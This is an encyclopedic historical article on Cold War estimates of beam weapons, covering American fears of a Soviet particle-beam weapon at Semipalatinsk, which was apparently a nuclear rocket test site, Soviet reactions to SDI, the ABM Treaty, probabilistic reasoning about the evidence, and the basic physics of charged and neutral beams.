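# Overestimated Weapons of the Cold War: Soviet Particle Beams, the Strategic Defense Initiative and Fears over AGI

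## Beam weapons, missile defence and the two alarms

A directed-energy weapon damages its target with a beam of light, particles or microwaves instead of a projectile or a blast. In the last fifteen years of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each grew alarmed that the other might use such beams to destroy nuclear missiles in flight. In the late 1970s, some American officials said that the Soviet Union was close to a particle-beam weapon that could do this. In the 1980s, President Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a missile-defence research programme that the press nicknamed "Star Wars", alarmed Soviet leaders, although their own scientists doubted that it would work. Neither side ever put such a weapon into service. The two alarms show how governments estimate a rival's technology before it exists. American and Chinese officials now face the same problem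 when they fear that the other country will be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive work.

### How a ballistic missile flies

Both alarms concerned the intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry nuclear warheads more than 5,500 kilometres. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) divides its flight into three phases. The engines burn during the boost phase, which lasts three to five minutes. The warheads then coast through space in the midcourse phase, which lasts 20 to 30 minutes on a flight from North Korea to the continental United States. The terminal phase begins when the warheads re-enter the atmosphere at an altitude of about 100 kilometres, and it lasts less than a minute.

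*Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space* (Carter, 1984), a background paper for the US Congress, describes the flight of a hypothetical Soviet missile with the engine timings of the American MX. The missile's three stages burn for 55, 55 and 60 seconds and carry it to an altitude of about 200 kilometres. They leave a small steerable vehicle, the "bus", carrying ten warheads. Over the next 500 seconds or so, the bus repeatedly adjusts its course, releasing each warhead towards a different target and scattering decoys.

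A defender who hits the rocket before the bus starts releasing warheads therefore stops ten of them with one shot. The rocket is also easier to damage than a warhead, and its intense heat is hard to imitate with a decoy. The last seconds of thrust supply much of the speed the warheads need, so a hit at any moment up to burnout makes them fall far short. But the defender has only minutes to act, and must see and shoot from space, over enemy territory. Beams are attractive because laser light crosses 4,000 kilometres in about a hundredth of a second, during which the rocket moves some 50 metres.

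### Retaliation, and why a defence could look like an attack

Neither power could stop a large missile attack, so each relied on the threat of striking back. Reagan (1983), in *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative*, described this as deterrence "through the promise of retaliation". This worked only if enough weapons would survive a first strike and still reach their targets, though a small number would be enough. The Soviet Union had 8,000 to 10,000 nuclear warheads, and Carter estimated that about one two-thousandth of its explosive power, spread over the ten largest American cities, could kill several million people.

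A partial defence upsets this arrangement because it works better against retaliation than against a first strike. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country can shoot down 500 warheads. If its rival attacks first with 8,000, then 7,500 get through. But if the country strikes first and destroys most of the rival's weapons on the ground, perhaps 600 come back, and the same defence stops all but 100. Carter calls this "ragged retaliation", in which a damaged and possibly disordered force faces a defence on full alert. A defence too weak to protect a country from a surprise attack might therefore still be useful to a government that planned to launch one, and its rival had to consider that possibility.

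Within days of Reagan's speech of 23 March 1983, Yuri Andropov, the general secretary of the Communist Party, told *Pravda* that the United States wanted a first-strike capability that would leave Soviet forces unable to strike back. The US embassy reported the interview in *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union to the Department of State*. Andropov called the plan "a bid to disarm the Soviet Union", as translated in Time's *Reagan for the Defense*. This was more than propaganda, since American analysts reasoned about Soviet defences in the same way. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, a study based on the papers of a Soviet defence-industry adviser, quotes a US intelligence estimate from the same year. According to the estimate, Soviet leaders would have little confidence in their defences against a full American attack, but would see "considerable value in reducing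 the impact of a degraded U.S. retaliatory attack".

Carter listed several weak points in the inference. A very effective defence might protect the other side's missiles from a first strike. Planners can also retarget and time the surviving weapons so that the retaliation is not ragged, and any defence makes an attacker less sure of success. Striking first carries some advantage with or without a shield, and that advantage is only one factor in a government's decision whether to attack.

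Even so, the two sides were unlikely to agree on how good a given defence was. Carter observed that the owner knows all its hidden flaws and may expect little of it, while the attacker's planners tend to give it the benefit of the doubt. According to the American Physical Society, a defence against nuclear missiles gives decisive protection only once it is nearly perfect, but it starts to affect the arms race at once. A rival may therefore have reason to respond to a defence long before its owner would rely on it.

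In 1972 the two governments had tried to remove the problem with the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. Article I, quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *ABM Treaty excerpts*, barred each from deploying defences "of the territory of its country". Each could keep two sites with up to 100 interceptors at each, and a 1974 protocol, which Dawn's *The ABM Treaty* summarises, cut the two sites to one. Article V banned the development, testing or deployment of defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. NTI, a nuclear security non-profit, also notes that an attached text, Agreed Statement D, required the parties to discuss limits on new kinds of missile defence if they appeared. Laboratory research stayed legal, as did fixed systems at agreed test ranges. A country could therefore work on beam weapons for years without breaking the treaty, which could leave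 its rival unsure whether it intended to break it. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

### Four kinds of beam

A laser produces an intense, narrow beam of light, which mirrors can focus on a distant target. The type Carter found most often discussed got its energy from the reaction of hydrogen with fluorine and would have burned through a missile's skin over several seconds.

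A charged-particle beam is a stream of electrons or protons that an accelerator has brought close to the speed of light. It deposits its energy inside the target instead of on the surface, but the Earth's magnetic field bends it, which makes long shots through space very hard to aim.

The Earth's magnetic field does not bend a beam of neutral particles. To make one, the machine accelerates hydrogen atoms that carry an extra electron, then strips off that electron as they leave. However, even very thin air knocks off the remaining electron, leaving the particles charged so that the field bends them again. Carter estimated that such a beam could not attack a missile below about 160 kilometres.

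A nuclear-pumped X-ray laser takes its energy from an exploding nuclear bomb. Thin rods around the bomb turn a small part of that energy into a single pulse of X-rays, and the explosion destroys the device.

Carter judged in 1984 that the technology for every one of these was far from what an efficient defence would need. The US Defense Department still requested about $790 million for unclassified directed-energy work in fiscal year 2025. However, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, it has no known directed-energy "program of record", the formal status of an established acquisition programme.

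### Who did the estimating

Three American organisations matter most. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) was a civilian body with its own scientists. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) served the Pentagon as a whole, and Air Force intelligence served the branch that would have to fight Soviet missiles and aircraft. Together they produced the National Intelligence Estimate, a formal judgement agreed among the agencies, in which any of them could record a dissent in a footnote.

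In *CIA's Analysis of Soviet Science and Technology*, a history generous to the CIA, Smith describes a long struggle between the CIA and the military agencies over who should analyse what. A 1952 directive gave the military agencies the lead on weapons and the CIA the lead on basic science, but the CIA kept building up its own weapons analysts. Particle beams belonged to both categories, since they were an unsolved physics problem and a possible weapon. CIA analysts thought themselves objective and suspected the services of ulterior motives, while the services thought the CIA ignorant of military realities, and Smith writes that "neither was entirely wrong."

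In Moscow, the Politburo, the small committee at the head of the Communist Party, made the final decisions. The party's Central Committee and the Council of Ministers issued the decrees that launched large weapons programmes, and the Military-Industrial Commission oversaw the defence industry. Two ministries did most of the relevant work. The Ministry of General Machine Building made missiles and spacecraft, and the Ministry of the Radio Industry handled missile defence, early warning, and command and control. The General Staff planned for war and helped draft arms-control positions. Scientists from the Academy of Sciences, including the plasma physicists Evgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev, served as advisers.

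Westwick (2008), in *The strategic offense initiative?*, found that sceptical advice from scientists conflicted with the interests of the Soviet ministries and design bureaus, which had their own systems to build. Podvig's documents also indicate that political and military leaders' worries about missile defence being destabilising played almost no part in how the defence industry chose its projects. American observers could easily take a Soviet programme for part of a considered, unified strategy, when it might have owed as much to a ministry's desire for funding.

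Podvig and Westwick supply most of the Soviet dates in this chronology.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1972 | The United States and the Soviet Union sign the ABM Treaty. |
| 1976 | The Soviet Union starts Skif, a project for a space-based laser to attack satellites. |
| 1977 | Claims that the Soviet Union is developing a particle-beam weapon at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, reach the American public. |
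| 23 March 1983 | Reagan calls for a defence against ballistic missiles. |
| 1984 | The US government formally establishes SDI. |
| 15 July 1985 | Soviet leaders approve a broad programme of research on missile defence and space weapons. |
| October 1986 | At the Reykjavik summit Mikhail Gorbachev offers large cuts in offensive weapons, then withdraws them when Reagan will not limit SDI. |
| May 1987 | Skif-DM, a test craft for the Skif laser, fails to reach orbit. |
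| December 1987 | Reagan and Gorbachev sign a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles, with no limits on SDI. |
| 1989 | Soviet negotiators retreat from tying cuts in long-range weapons to SDI. |
| 1992 | American visitors reach the disputed installation at Semipalatinsk. |

### Estimating a weapon that does not yet exist

American intelligence became good at assessing missiles that the Soviet Union had already deployed. Smith summarises policymakers' questions about them as "how many, how capable, and where located". Analysts used photographs from the CORONA satellites to count and locate the missiles, and by September 1964 these photographs covered all 25 Soviet ICBM complexes then in existence. To estimate capability, analysts used signals that Soviet missiles sent to their own engineers during test flights and that American stations intercepted.

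Assessing a missile could go badly even once it was being flight-tested. The Soviet Union began testing the SS-8 in 1961, and by early 1963 the US agencies were deadlocked because the same data fit a warhead of about 3,500 pounds or one of about 17,500. Two expert panels favoured the small missile, but the Air Force and the DIA still recorded a dissent. The agencies agreed only after the Soviet Union paraded the missile in November 1964 and they could see how big it was.

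Observers cannot see a weapon in development on parade, and often there is no test flight to watch. Before asking how many there are, they have to answer three other questions, and they can get any one of them wrong even if the others are right.

One difficulty was working out what a facility or weapon was for. Photographs from U-2 spy planes showed an 880-foot-long structure that reminded an analyst of a Maryland chicken house. After much analysis, it was eventually identified as a radar from its radio emissions. CIA and Air Force analysts also argued over what the Soviet Union was building at Semipalatinsk, and more detailed data did not usually end such arguments. Soviet observers of SDI faced a similar problem, fearing that a laser able to destroy a rising missile might also hit targets on the ground.

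A feasible missile defence needs sensors, aiming, power, command links and some way to survive attack, as well as a working beam. American engineers showed in the early 1960s that one missile could intercept another, yet twenty years later, Carter noted, experts still considered systems of that type relatively inefficient. Soviet estimators were trying to assess a defence that its own sponsors had not yet designed. Most of the SDI concepts were so vague in 1984 that Carter, with full access to classified studies, could not analyse them as closely as earlier systems such as the MX.

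A feasible project can still take a very long time after a government approves it. Eight years after Skif began, its engineers had produced no hardware because they lacked a laser suitable for use in space. Even if a weapon worked, a single prototype would have provided no defence. One of Carter's illustrative laser defences needed 160 satellites, because only about one in eleven would be within useful range of the Soviet missile fields at any moment.

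Suppose an analyst thinks it 50 per cent likely that a mysterious building houses a beam-weapon project, 20 per cent likely that such a project can succeed, and 50 per cent likely that a successful one would be ready within ten years. Multiplying these probabilities gives a 5 per cent chance of facing the weapon within ten years. A worst-case estimate assumes the most dangerous answer to each question, so it predicts a weapon within the decade from the same evidence.

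Even a 5 per cent chance can justify research or a cheap countermeasure when the possible loss is the ability to deter a nuclear attack. An official can support such spending as insurance while thinking that the threat will probably never arrive. The Soviet decree of July 1985 was insurance in this sense. It ordered a technical base by 1995 "in case" the country needed a multi-layered missile defence, but did not commit anyone to deploying one.

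A foreign observer, though, can see laboratories and budgets more easily than the reasoning behind them, and may mistake research meant as a hedge for a plan to build a weapon. This pattern has continued since the Cold War. The American Physical Society reports that US missile defences give Russia and China an incentive to build new offensive weapons as hedges against future American breakthroughs, and that these developments appear to be generating a new nuclear arms race.

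## How satellite evidence became a Soviet beam weapon

The American alarm over Soviet particle beams rested mainly on one installation, about 35 miles south of Semipalatinsk in Soviet Kazakhstan, where engineers were testing reactors for nuclear rockets at a complex called Baikal-1. Nobody in Washington knew this. The CIA called the site URDF-3, short for "unidentified research and development facility three", and Air Force intelligence called it PNUT, for "possible nuclear underground test". Major General George Keegan, the head of Air Force intelligence until January 1977, came to believe that the engineers were testing a charged-particle beam that could destroy American nuclear warheads in flight.

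Keegan's supporters described their evidence to the press in detail, and Americans visited the site fifteen years later, so we can compare each observation with the object that produced it.

### Two machines that use hydrogen

Clarence Robinson's *Article on Soviet Beam Weapons* (1977) is the fullest account of Keegan's case. Robinson, the military editor of the trade magazine Aviation Week & Space Technology, relied largely on unnamed officials, many of them sympathetic to Keegan. They described a machine powered by a nuclear explosion inside a buried steel sphere. Cables carried the energy into a large building, where giant capacitors stored it for a fraction of a second. An injector then fired an intense stream of electrons into a "collective accelerator", which uses a wave in the electron stream to drag heavier protons up to nearly the speed of light. Magnets steered the protons into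 an underground tube about a kilometre long, which the engineers pumped empty to imitate the vacuum of space.

A nuclear rocket is simpler. A reactor heats hydrogen, which rushes out through a nozzle and pushes the rocket forward. The appendix to the CIA's *The Soviet Space Nuclear Power Program* (1991) explains that hydrogen is used because the speed of the exhaust depends on the square root of its temperature divided by its molecular weight. An ordinary rocket burning hydrogen with oxygen produces steam, which has a molecular weight of 18, while hydrogen alone has a molecular weight of 2. At the same temperature, hydrogen therefore leaves √(18/2), or three, times as fast. A site that tests nuclear rockets needs a great deal of hydrogen and has to release all of it.

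### What the Americans saw

The main building was 200 feet wide and 700 feet long, with reinforced-concrete walls 10 feet thick. Keegan's side believed that the capacitors were at one end and that the injector and accelerator ran along the length. Pike (1992) reports in *The Death-Beam Gap* that the building instead housed the reactor tests, and that it was so large because the staff had to be able to service three reactors at once. The thick walls were consistent with both explanations, since reactors and powerful accelerators both need heavy shielding against radiation.

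The buried spheres seemed more revealing. Reconnaissance satellite images showed Soviet workers digging four holes through solid granite and hollowing out a large chamber. In a nearby building, workers made enough curved steel segments for two spheres, each about 18 metres across. Keegan's side believed the spheres would capture the energy of nuclear explosions, though some other American physicists thought they were for storing nuclear material underground.

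They were tanks for liquid hydrogen. According to Pike, the builders assembled three of them from segments shaped like slices of orange peel. They filled the gap between each tank and the bedrock with concrete, so the rock supported the tank and the metal could be fairly thin. Robinson's officials, however, had described the segments as "extremely thick". Pike does not explain the discrepancy. It matters because a vessel that must contain a nuclear explosion needs far stronger walls than a tank supported by granite. If the analysts overestimated the thickness, that error would have made a fuel tank look much more like part of a weapon.

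Satellite photographs also showed tank cars of liquid hydrogen near the site. The cars were supplying the buried tanks, but Keegan's side thought some of the hydrogen would cushion the sphere around the nuclear explosion. The rest would help to empty the long beam tube, because stray gas freezes onto a cold enough surface and leaves a better vacuum. American scientists objected that liquid hydrogen was too volatile and dangerous for this, and the Air Force replied with Soviet papers on exactly that use.

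Five rings of sensors, about 5 kilometres apart, once surrounded the main building. Each ring had a sensor every 5 degrees, for a total of 360. American analysts at first thought the sensors tracked drifting clouds of hydrogen, but the layout was so precise that some later decided it must be for tracking a beam or measuring where it hit. This was hard to reconcile with the rest of the theory, in which the test beam never left a tube one kilometre long. The sensors measured radiation escaping from rocket tests in the open air, so the analysts' first idea was much closer to the truth.

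The last clue came from an early-warning satellite, of the kind that watches for the heat of missile launches. Robinson reported that it had helped to detect tests at Semipalatinsk on seven occasions since November 1975, and that the tests released burning hydrogen and traces of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. Keegan and his advisers had predicted that the experiments would force the Soviet engineers to release hydrogen gas and that early-warning satellites would be able to detect it. Some American scientists added that the gas probably carried radioactive debris from the nuclear explosions, and that the engineers burned it high in the air to protect people below. Pike instead explains the flames as exhaust from the rocket reactors.

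### Arguments inside the government

Keegan had followed Soviet work on beams since 1973, and in 1975 he took his findings to William Colby, the director of the CIA. Two groups of experts examined the evidence. Robinson's account of what happened comes mostly from Keegan's admirers, but it is still useful because it includes details that are awkward for them.

A panel of the Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board met for three days at the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory in California and rejected nearly every part of the supposed weapon: the explosive power source, the energy storage, the power transmission and the accelerator. Its members said that nobody could control or stabilise such a beam anyway. Even if they were right about the physics, that did not establish what was inside the building.

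Keegan responded by recruiting young physicists to go through the objections one at a time. Critics had doubted that anyone could weld thick steel strongly enough for the spheres, but his team found that Soviet factories had used a suitable method for years. Critics had also said that the pulses of power would burn up any known cable, and the team pointed to pressurised gas lines that American companies had invented. The team found that Soviet capacitors using pressurised water held 40 times as much energy per unit of volume as Western ones. An institute in Novosibirsk had generators that might serve as electron injectors if scaled up, and it was already exporting them to the United States. Within a few months the team had concluded that Soviet scientists had solved every problem the panel had raised.

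The other group was the CIA's Nuclear Intelligence Panel, which Colby convened to hear Keegan's case. It also met for three days. According to one of Robinson's officials, the panel found no technological errors in the Air Force's work and agreed that the Soviet Union was making a massive effort, involving hundreds of laboratories, to develop the technology for beam or other energy weapons. But it did not accept the conclusion about Semipalatinsk. Its members could believe that Soviet scientists had developed the separate technologies, but they saw no proof that anyone had combined them into a weapon there.

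Keegan's physicists had shown that Soviet scientists were good at several things a beam weapon would need. This made it more likely that the Soviet Union could try to build one, but an excellent electron generator at an institute in Novosibirsk was poor evidence about a concrete building hundreds of miles away.

The sceptics had no satisfactory explanation of their own, although they and the CIA's nuclear advisers proposed about 20 over the years. One was that the site tested supersonic ramjets, jet engines that use their forward speed to compress incoming air. Another was that it tested commercial nuclear reactors, since its layout resembled that of some Soviet ones. The Air Force was satisfied that it had disproved them all. That left only Keegan's theory, but eliminating the others was weak evidence for it, because nobody knew whether the list was complete.

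### Aviation Week and the official replies

Keegan's case became public a few months after he retired. On 2 May 1977, Aviation Week (1977) announced in an editorial that the Soviet Union had made a breakthrough in high-energy physics that "may soon provide" a beam weapon able to neutralise the entire American ballistic missile force. Robinson's article in the same issue reported that some officials expected a prototype as early as 1978 and an operational weapon by 1980.

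The article was more careful than the editorial. Robinson acknowledged that officials disagreed widely about whether the Soviet Union was building or testing such a device, and wrote that the seven events at Semipalatinsk "may be related" to one. The editorial, as quoted in The New York Times' *Soviet Breakthrough Is Reported in Work on an Anti-Missile Beam* (1977), claimed "hard proof of eight successful Soviet tests" of beam-weapon technology. The eighth was presumably an experiment at Azgir, near the Caspian Sea, where officials Robinson cited believed that Soviet engineers had tried out a new power generator in an underground chamber, though nobody had reported seeing a beam there or at Semipalatinsk.

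The Pentagon replied the same day that its senior officials did not believe in the breakthrough and considered the possibility "remote". One Pentagon official told The New York Times that the article was highly speculative but possibly true, and that the Russians were certainly "working on something".

Over the following weeks the denials, which Pike collects, became firmer. President Jimmy Carter said constant monitoring of the Soviet Union showed no likelihood at all of a breakthrough that would endanger the United States. Defense Secretary Harold Brown, a physicist, called the claim "without foundation" and said every technically qualified person he knew who had studied the matter agreed. The CIA said it did not believe the Soviet Union had achieved a breakthrough that could lead to a charged-particle weapon capable of neutralising ballistic missiles. Vice Admiral Bobby Inman, the acting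 director of the DIA, told Congress there was "no basis in available evidence" for crediting the Soviet Union with success.

Lieutenant General Daniel Graham, a former director of the DIA, objected for a different reason. He said that a single worst-case analysis might be right, but a conclusion that depended on a whole group of them never was.

All these officials were right that there was no weapon, but none of them said what the building was, so readers impressed by Keegan's evidence had no alternative explanation. Some in the Air Force, Keegan's old service, also continued to take the theory seriously after the denials. In June 1979, the Air Force Avionics Laboratory (1979) was assessing possible weak points in "prospective" Soviet charged-particle weapons.

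### Why Keegan's side thought the sceptics complacent

Keegan's supporters had grounds for complaint. The United States had tried to develop a charged-particle beam weapon in a Defense Department project called Seesaw, and had given up after several years. Some of the experts who judged Keegan's evidence had worked on Seesaw. To his supporters, they seemed to be reasoning that if Americans could not build the weapon, the Russians certainly could not. One American physicist called this "the original not-invented-here attitude". It is a bad argument, since Soviet laboratories were ahead in some of the relevant technology, and Keegan's team had won several of the detailed disputes about what those laboratories could make.

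They could also point to Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the Second World War. In December 1945 he told a Senate committee that an accurate 3,000-mile rocket was impossible and would remain so for a very long time. Both superpowers had such missiles by the end of the 1950s. Aviation Week's editorial said that elderly scientists habitually declared the next generation's breakthroughs impossible, and accused the intelligence agencies of "a conspiracy of skepticism and silence". According to one of Robinson's officials, almost none of the Air Force's evidence reached the president or the National Security Council. The exception was a letter in which Colby told Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, about a nuclear-related facility with an unknown function.

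A month later, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, made a calmer version of the case in *Laser and Charged Particle Beam Weapons* (1977). The paper described the belief in a large Soviet lead as a minority view within American intelligence and did not endorse it. It argued that Soviet progress was unusually hard to judge. The United States had normally developed new technologies first and could use its own experience to assess Soviet work, but it had little experience with beam weapons. The Soviet effort appeared to be much larger than the American one, although the paper acknowledged that spending is not always a reliable guide to results. It warned that conclusive evidence might come only after "a technological Pearl Harbor".

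The Heritage Foundation concluded that the United States should spend more on research, spread it over several approaches and prepare a hedge against a Soviet breakthrough. This advice made sense whether or not Keegan was right about Semipalatinsk.

Keegan seems to have been less certain than the magazine. An official told Robinson that Keegan admitted he could be wrong about the weapon, but not about the Soviet will to build one or the resources going into it.

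### Multiplying the assumptions

A simple calculation illustrates Graham's objection. Suppose a conclusion depends on six readings of the evidence, each 70 per cent likely to be right regardless of whether the others are. The chance that all six are right is 0.7⁶, or about 12 per cent. An analyst who checks them one at a time will find each more likely right than wrong, and may never notice that they are unlikely to all be right.

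Keegan's team listed seven technologies that a beam weapon needed, and a failure in any of them would have been enough to prevent it. If each had a 70 per cent chance of success, the chance of all seven succeeding would be about 8 per cent. The team sensibly investigated each technology and raised its estimated probability, but even at 90 per cent each, the chance of all seven is only 48 per cent. The CIA's nuclear advisers had made a similar point at the beginning, when they found it hard to imagine that Soviet engineers had perfected some seven critical technologies in the time available without American intelligence detecting it.

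The readings of the site were probably correlated, however. If the building really was a beam laboratory, the spheres, the hydrogen and the sensors were all more likely to be related to a beam. If there was a 50 per cent chance that it was one, and each of the six readings was 95 per cent likely to be right if it was and 45 per cent likely if it was not, each reading on its own would still be 70 per cent likely to be right. But the chance that all six were right would be about 37 per cent, three times as high as if they were independent. If the readings were perfectly correlated, it would be 70 per cent.

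Correlation makes the chain less fragile than Graham suggested, but it also makes the evidence weaker. If all six readings follow from the same initial belief, they are closer to a single piece of evidence than to six independent signs of a beam, which would strongly confirm one another, and they fail together if the belief is wrong. There is some reason to think that the readings did follow from an initial belief. Robinson reports that a civilian Air Force scientist in Ohio linked the site to beam weapons long before the satellites detected any hydrogen, and the sensor rings had a more ordinary interpretation before they were linked to a beam.

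The calculation is also limited because multiplying the probabilities of the individual interpretations gives only the probability that all of them were right. The probability that the building had anything to do with beams was higher. A real beam laboratory might also have had sensors for hydrogen clouds, so Keegan's side could have misread some of the equipment and still been right about the site. To estimate this broader probability, an analyst had to compare the beam theory with its rivals.

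### The explanation nobody listed

The hydrogen was Keegan's best evidence, because his team had predicted it. But a successful prediction supports a theory only to the extent that the observation would have been less likely under the other explanations. Suppose, with invented figures, that before the hydrogen flames appeared an analyst saw a 20 per cent chance that the site was a beam laboratory, and divided the other 80 per cent among ramjets, commercial reactors and other explanations. Suppose also that a beam laboratory had an 80 per cent chance of releasing large amounts of hydrogen, and each of the alternatives only a 5 per cent chance. The flames would then raise the probability of a beam laboratory from 20 to 80 per cent.

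We can add the nuclear rocket to the list of possible explanations, with the same starting chance as the beam. A site for testing such rockets would almost certainly release hydrogen.

| Explanation | Chance before the flames | Chance of hydrogen if true | Chance after the flames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam weapon | 20% | 80% | 41% |
| Nuclear rocket | 20% | 100% | 51% |
| Everything else | 60% | 5% | 8% |

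The flames still count against ramjets and commercial reactors, which helps the case for the beam. But they slightly favour the rocket over the beam, moving the odds of beam to rocket from even to four to five. The flames had looked close to decisive evidence for the beam when the shorter list of explanations left out the rocket.

The rocket explains the other observations at least as well, and more simply. The beam theory assumed that the spheres held explosions, the hydrogen cooled a tube and the sensors followed a beam. If it was a rocket, the tank cars filled the tanks, which supplied hydrogen to the reactor to be heated, and the sensors checked what had escaped.

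Pike found no indication that anyone had proposed nuclear rocket testing as an explanation, although some of the rejected theories were partly right. The commercial-reactor theory was right that the building contained a reactor, and the ramjet theory was right that an engine was expelling gas. When satellites detected pipes leading from the underground chamber, the CIA and the Air Force's advisory panel suggested that the pipes might carry ramjet exhaust.

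In July 1974, two experimenters at the Stanford Research Institute gave a man the coordinates of URDF-3 and asked him to describe it by "remote viewing", the supposed ability to see distant places with the mind. The analyst who evaluated the trial in *Experiment of URDF-3* admitted to wanting it to work, in the hope of learning the site's "true purpose", but it failed. The man sketched a large crane on rails very accurately, but he also described a 500-foot antenna, an outdoor pool and a three-storey main building, none of which existed. On the first day he had said that the Soviets were testing equipment for their space programme. The analyst dismissed the link with space because the site was not part of the Soviet launch and recovery areas. The link was a lucky guess among many wrong ones and is no evidence for remote viewing. It does show that someone had connected URDF-3 with the space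 programme three years before the public controversy, and that an analyst who knew the site well saw no reason to pursue the idea.

### What excused the mistake

The right answer was harder to think of in the 1970s than it is now. The Soviet Union had not announced a nuclear rocket programme, and no planned space mission obviously needed one. According to Pike, the United States had already ended its own programme by the time Soviet engineers began their tests. The CIA's 1991 paper dates the first Soviet tests of experimental rocket fuel to 1962, but its date for the first tests at close to full scale, 1975, is consistent with Pike's account. An American analyst could easily have assumed that both countries had lost interest in nuclear rockets.

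The Soviet authorities also scheduled reactor tests for times when American satellites could not photograph the site. Analysts therefore had pictures of the buildings and separate reports of burning hydrogen, and had to guess how the two were connected.

Some directed-energy research did take place at the test site. Pike reports that Soviet scientists used another reactor there, IGR, to test parts for nuclear rockets and ways of powering a laser directly from a reactor. He also mentions a suggestion that one reactor supplied fast-flowing hydrogen for a different type of laser. These were lasers, not particle beams, so the work does not support Keegan's interpretation of the spheres or the sensors. But it was not foolish to suspect some connection between Semipalatinsk and beam weapons.

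The rumour even reached the Soviet Union. According to an American trip report that Pike quotes, many young Russian scientists in the 1980s had read about the site in Western reports and were thrilled to be sent there, expecting to work on "Keegan's beam". They were disappointed to find that the beam did not exist.

Pike blames the confusion mainly on officials who favoured worst-case assessments and whose programmes stood to gain money and influence from them. The motive is plausible, but he offers no direct evidence that it shaped Keegan's judgement, and honest error is enough to explain the case. He calls the confusion one of the major intelligence failures of the Cold War. Keegan's group failed by reaching a wrong conclusion and holding on to it, while the CIA, the DIA and the defense secretary rejected that conclusion but failed to identify the site. The controversy still helped to win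 political support for larger American laser programmes.

### The 1992 visit and what it left open

According to Pike, the first suggestions that American intelligence had mistaken rocket test stands for a beam weapon came in early 1992, just after the Soviet Union collapsed, when Russian scientists were preparing to describe their nuclear rocket work in public. A secret CIA paper of October 1991 noted that environmental concerns had prevented the testing of nuclear rocket fuel at Semipalatinsk since 1985, so the agency's analysts already knew that such tests had taken place there. In September 1992 an American, Elliot Kennel, toured the site and wrote a report, which Pike relies on for what the large building and the buried tanks really were.

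Other sources also connect the site to nuclear rockets. NTI's *Baykal-1 (Baikal) Research Reactor Complex* draws on later interviews and visits and on information from Kazakhstan's atomic energy agency. It describes Baikal-1 as a branch of the Soviet organisation Luch, set up to test fuel for experimental nuclear rocket engines. It lists two research reactors and an unfinished third, which fits Pike's statement that the main building was designed for three. NTI's *IGR Nuclear Reactor Complex* likewise links the military experiments at the IGR reactor to the rocket programme. The site's purpose is therefore well established, but the identification of individual objects there depends much more on Pike and on Kennel's single visit.

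American intelligence reportedly observed more than half a dozen tests around 1976, but their dates did not seem to match those the Soviet side gave for its tests, and Pike could not tell which reactor had been running. NTI's account partly resolves this. According to the deputy chief engineer, whom visitors interviewed in 1997, the IVG-1 reactor first sustained a chain reaction on 7 March 1975, eight months before the earliest of the seven events that Robinson reported. A suitable reactor therefore existed in time, but this does not prove that it was running with hydrogen during those events.

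It is also unclear how the Americans detected the hydrogen. Pike assumed that early-warning satellites and reconnaissance aircraft had monitored the tests, but he could not see how either would recognise a flare of hot hydrogen containing traces of tritium. An infrared sensor can detect a hot plume, but identifying small amounts of a radioactive gas normally requires an air sample. Either the information came from another source, or the report of tritium was less reliable than it seemed in 1977.

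## What physics could rule out and what it could not

Physicists could assess whether a particle beam could do what Keegan feared, even without knowing what the building at Semipalatinsk was. A beam has to cross a long distance, stay narrow and deliver enough energy to damage its target, and the physics of each step was in American and Soviet textbooks. Without access to secrets, physicists could assume a generous design, calculate its performance and compare that with what the weapon would need to do. Several groups did this publicly between 1978 and 1987, first for particle beams and then for the lasers of SDI.

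### Bending a charged beam

A magnetic field pushes a moving charged particle sideways. If the particle crosses the field at right angles, it follows a circle of radius

r = p/(qB)

where p is its momentum, q its charge and B the strength of the field. Take an electron with an energy of 1 GeV (a billion electronvolts). Its momentum is about 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁹ kg m/s and its charge is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs. In a field of 0.00005 tesla, typical of the Earth's, the radius is about 67 kilometres. Over a distance s much shorter than r, the electron drifts about s²/(2r) from a straight line, so after 10 kilometres it lands some 750 metres to one side.

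A gunner who knows how far the beam will bend can correct for it by aiming about 4.3 degrees off a target 10 kilometres away. But the correction depends on how well the gunner knows the field and how uniform the beam is. If the electrons' energies vary by 1 per cent, so do their drifts, and the beam smears over 7.5 metres at 10 kilometres and about 30 metres at 20. A 1 per cent error in the assumed field shifts the whole beam by the same distances. The Heritage Foundation said in 1977 that irregularities in the Earth's field might spoil the aim, but found too little evidence for a firm conclusion.

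A 1 GeV electron crossing the field turns back once it is 133 kilometres away, the diameter of its circle, so no correction can help it hit a more distant target. Reaching a target 1,000 kilometres away across the field takes at least 7.5 GeV. Physics Today's *Directed energy weapons* (1983) describes an American test machine, RADLAC, that gave electrons up to 5 million electronvolts of energy per metre. At that rate, a 7.5 GeV accelerator, which would have to be in orbit, would be 1.5 kilometres long.

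In a vacuum, the beam also spreads, because its particles repel one another more strongly than its magnetic field squeezes them together. In air, the beam knocks electrons off molecules, and the loose charges cancel the repulsion, so the magnetic field can hold the beam together. But electrons passing close to atoms radiate their energy away, and at sea level a 1 GeV electron loses almost two-thirds of its energy about every 300 metres. A rapid series of pulses might reduce this loss, with each pulse heating and thinning the air for the next. Even then, small kinks in the beam can grow until it breaks up. In 1983, physicists doubted that such a weapon would ever reach more than a few kilometres through air.

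### What the MIT physicists concluded

Four physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, George Bekefi, Bernard Feld, John Parmentola and Kosta Tsipis, assessed particle-beam weapons in a 1978 report and later in the journal *Nature*. According to *Physics Today*, they found that bending and the buildup of electric charge around an accelerator firing in a vacuum both limited charged beams in space.

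That left neutral beams for use in space. A neutral beam does not bend, and its atoms do not repel one another, although Carter had noted that even thin air strips them of their electrons. The MIT group stressed the difficulty of aiming. A gunner firing tracer bullets can see a miss and correct it, but a beam of atoms is invisible in a vacuum, so the fire-control system cannot measure how far it missed.

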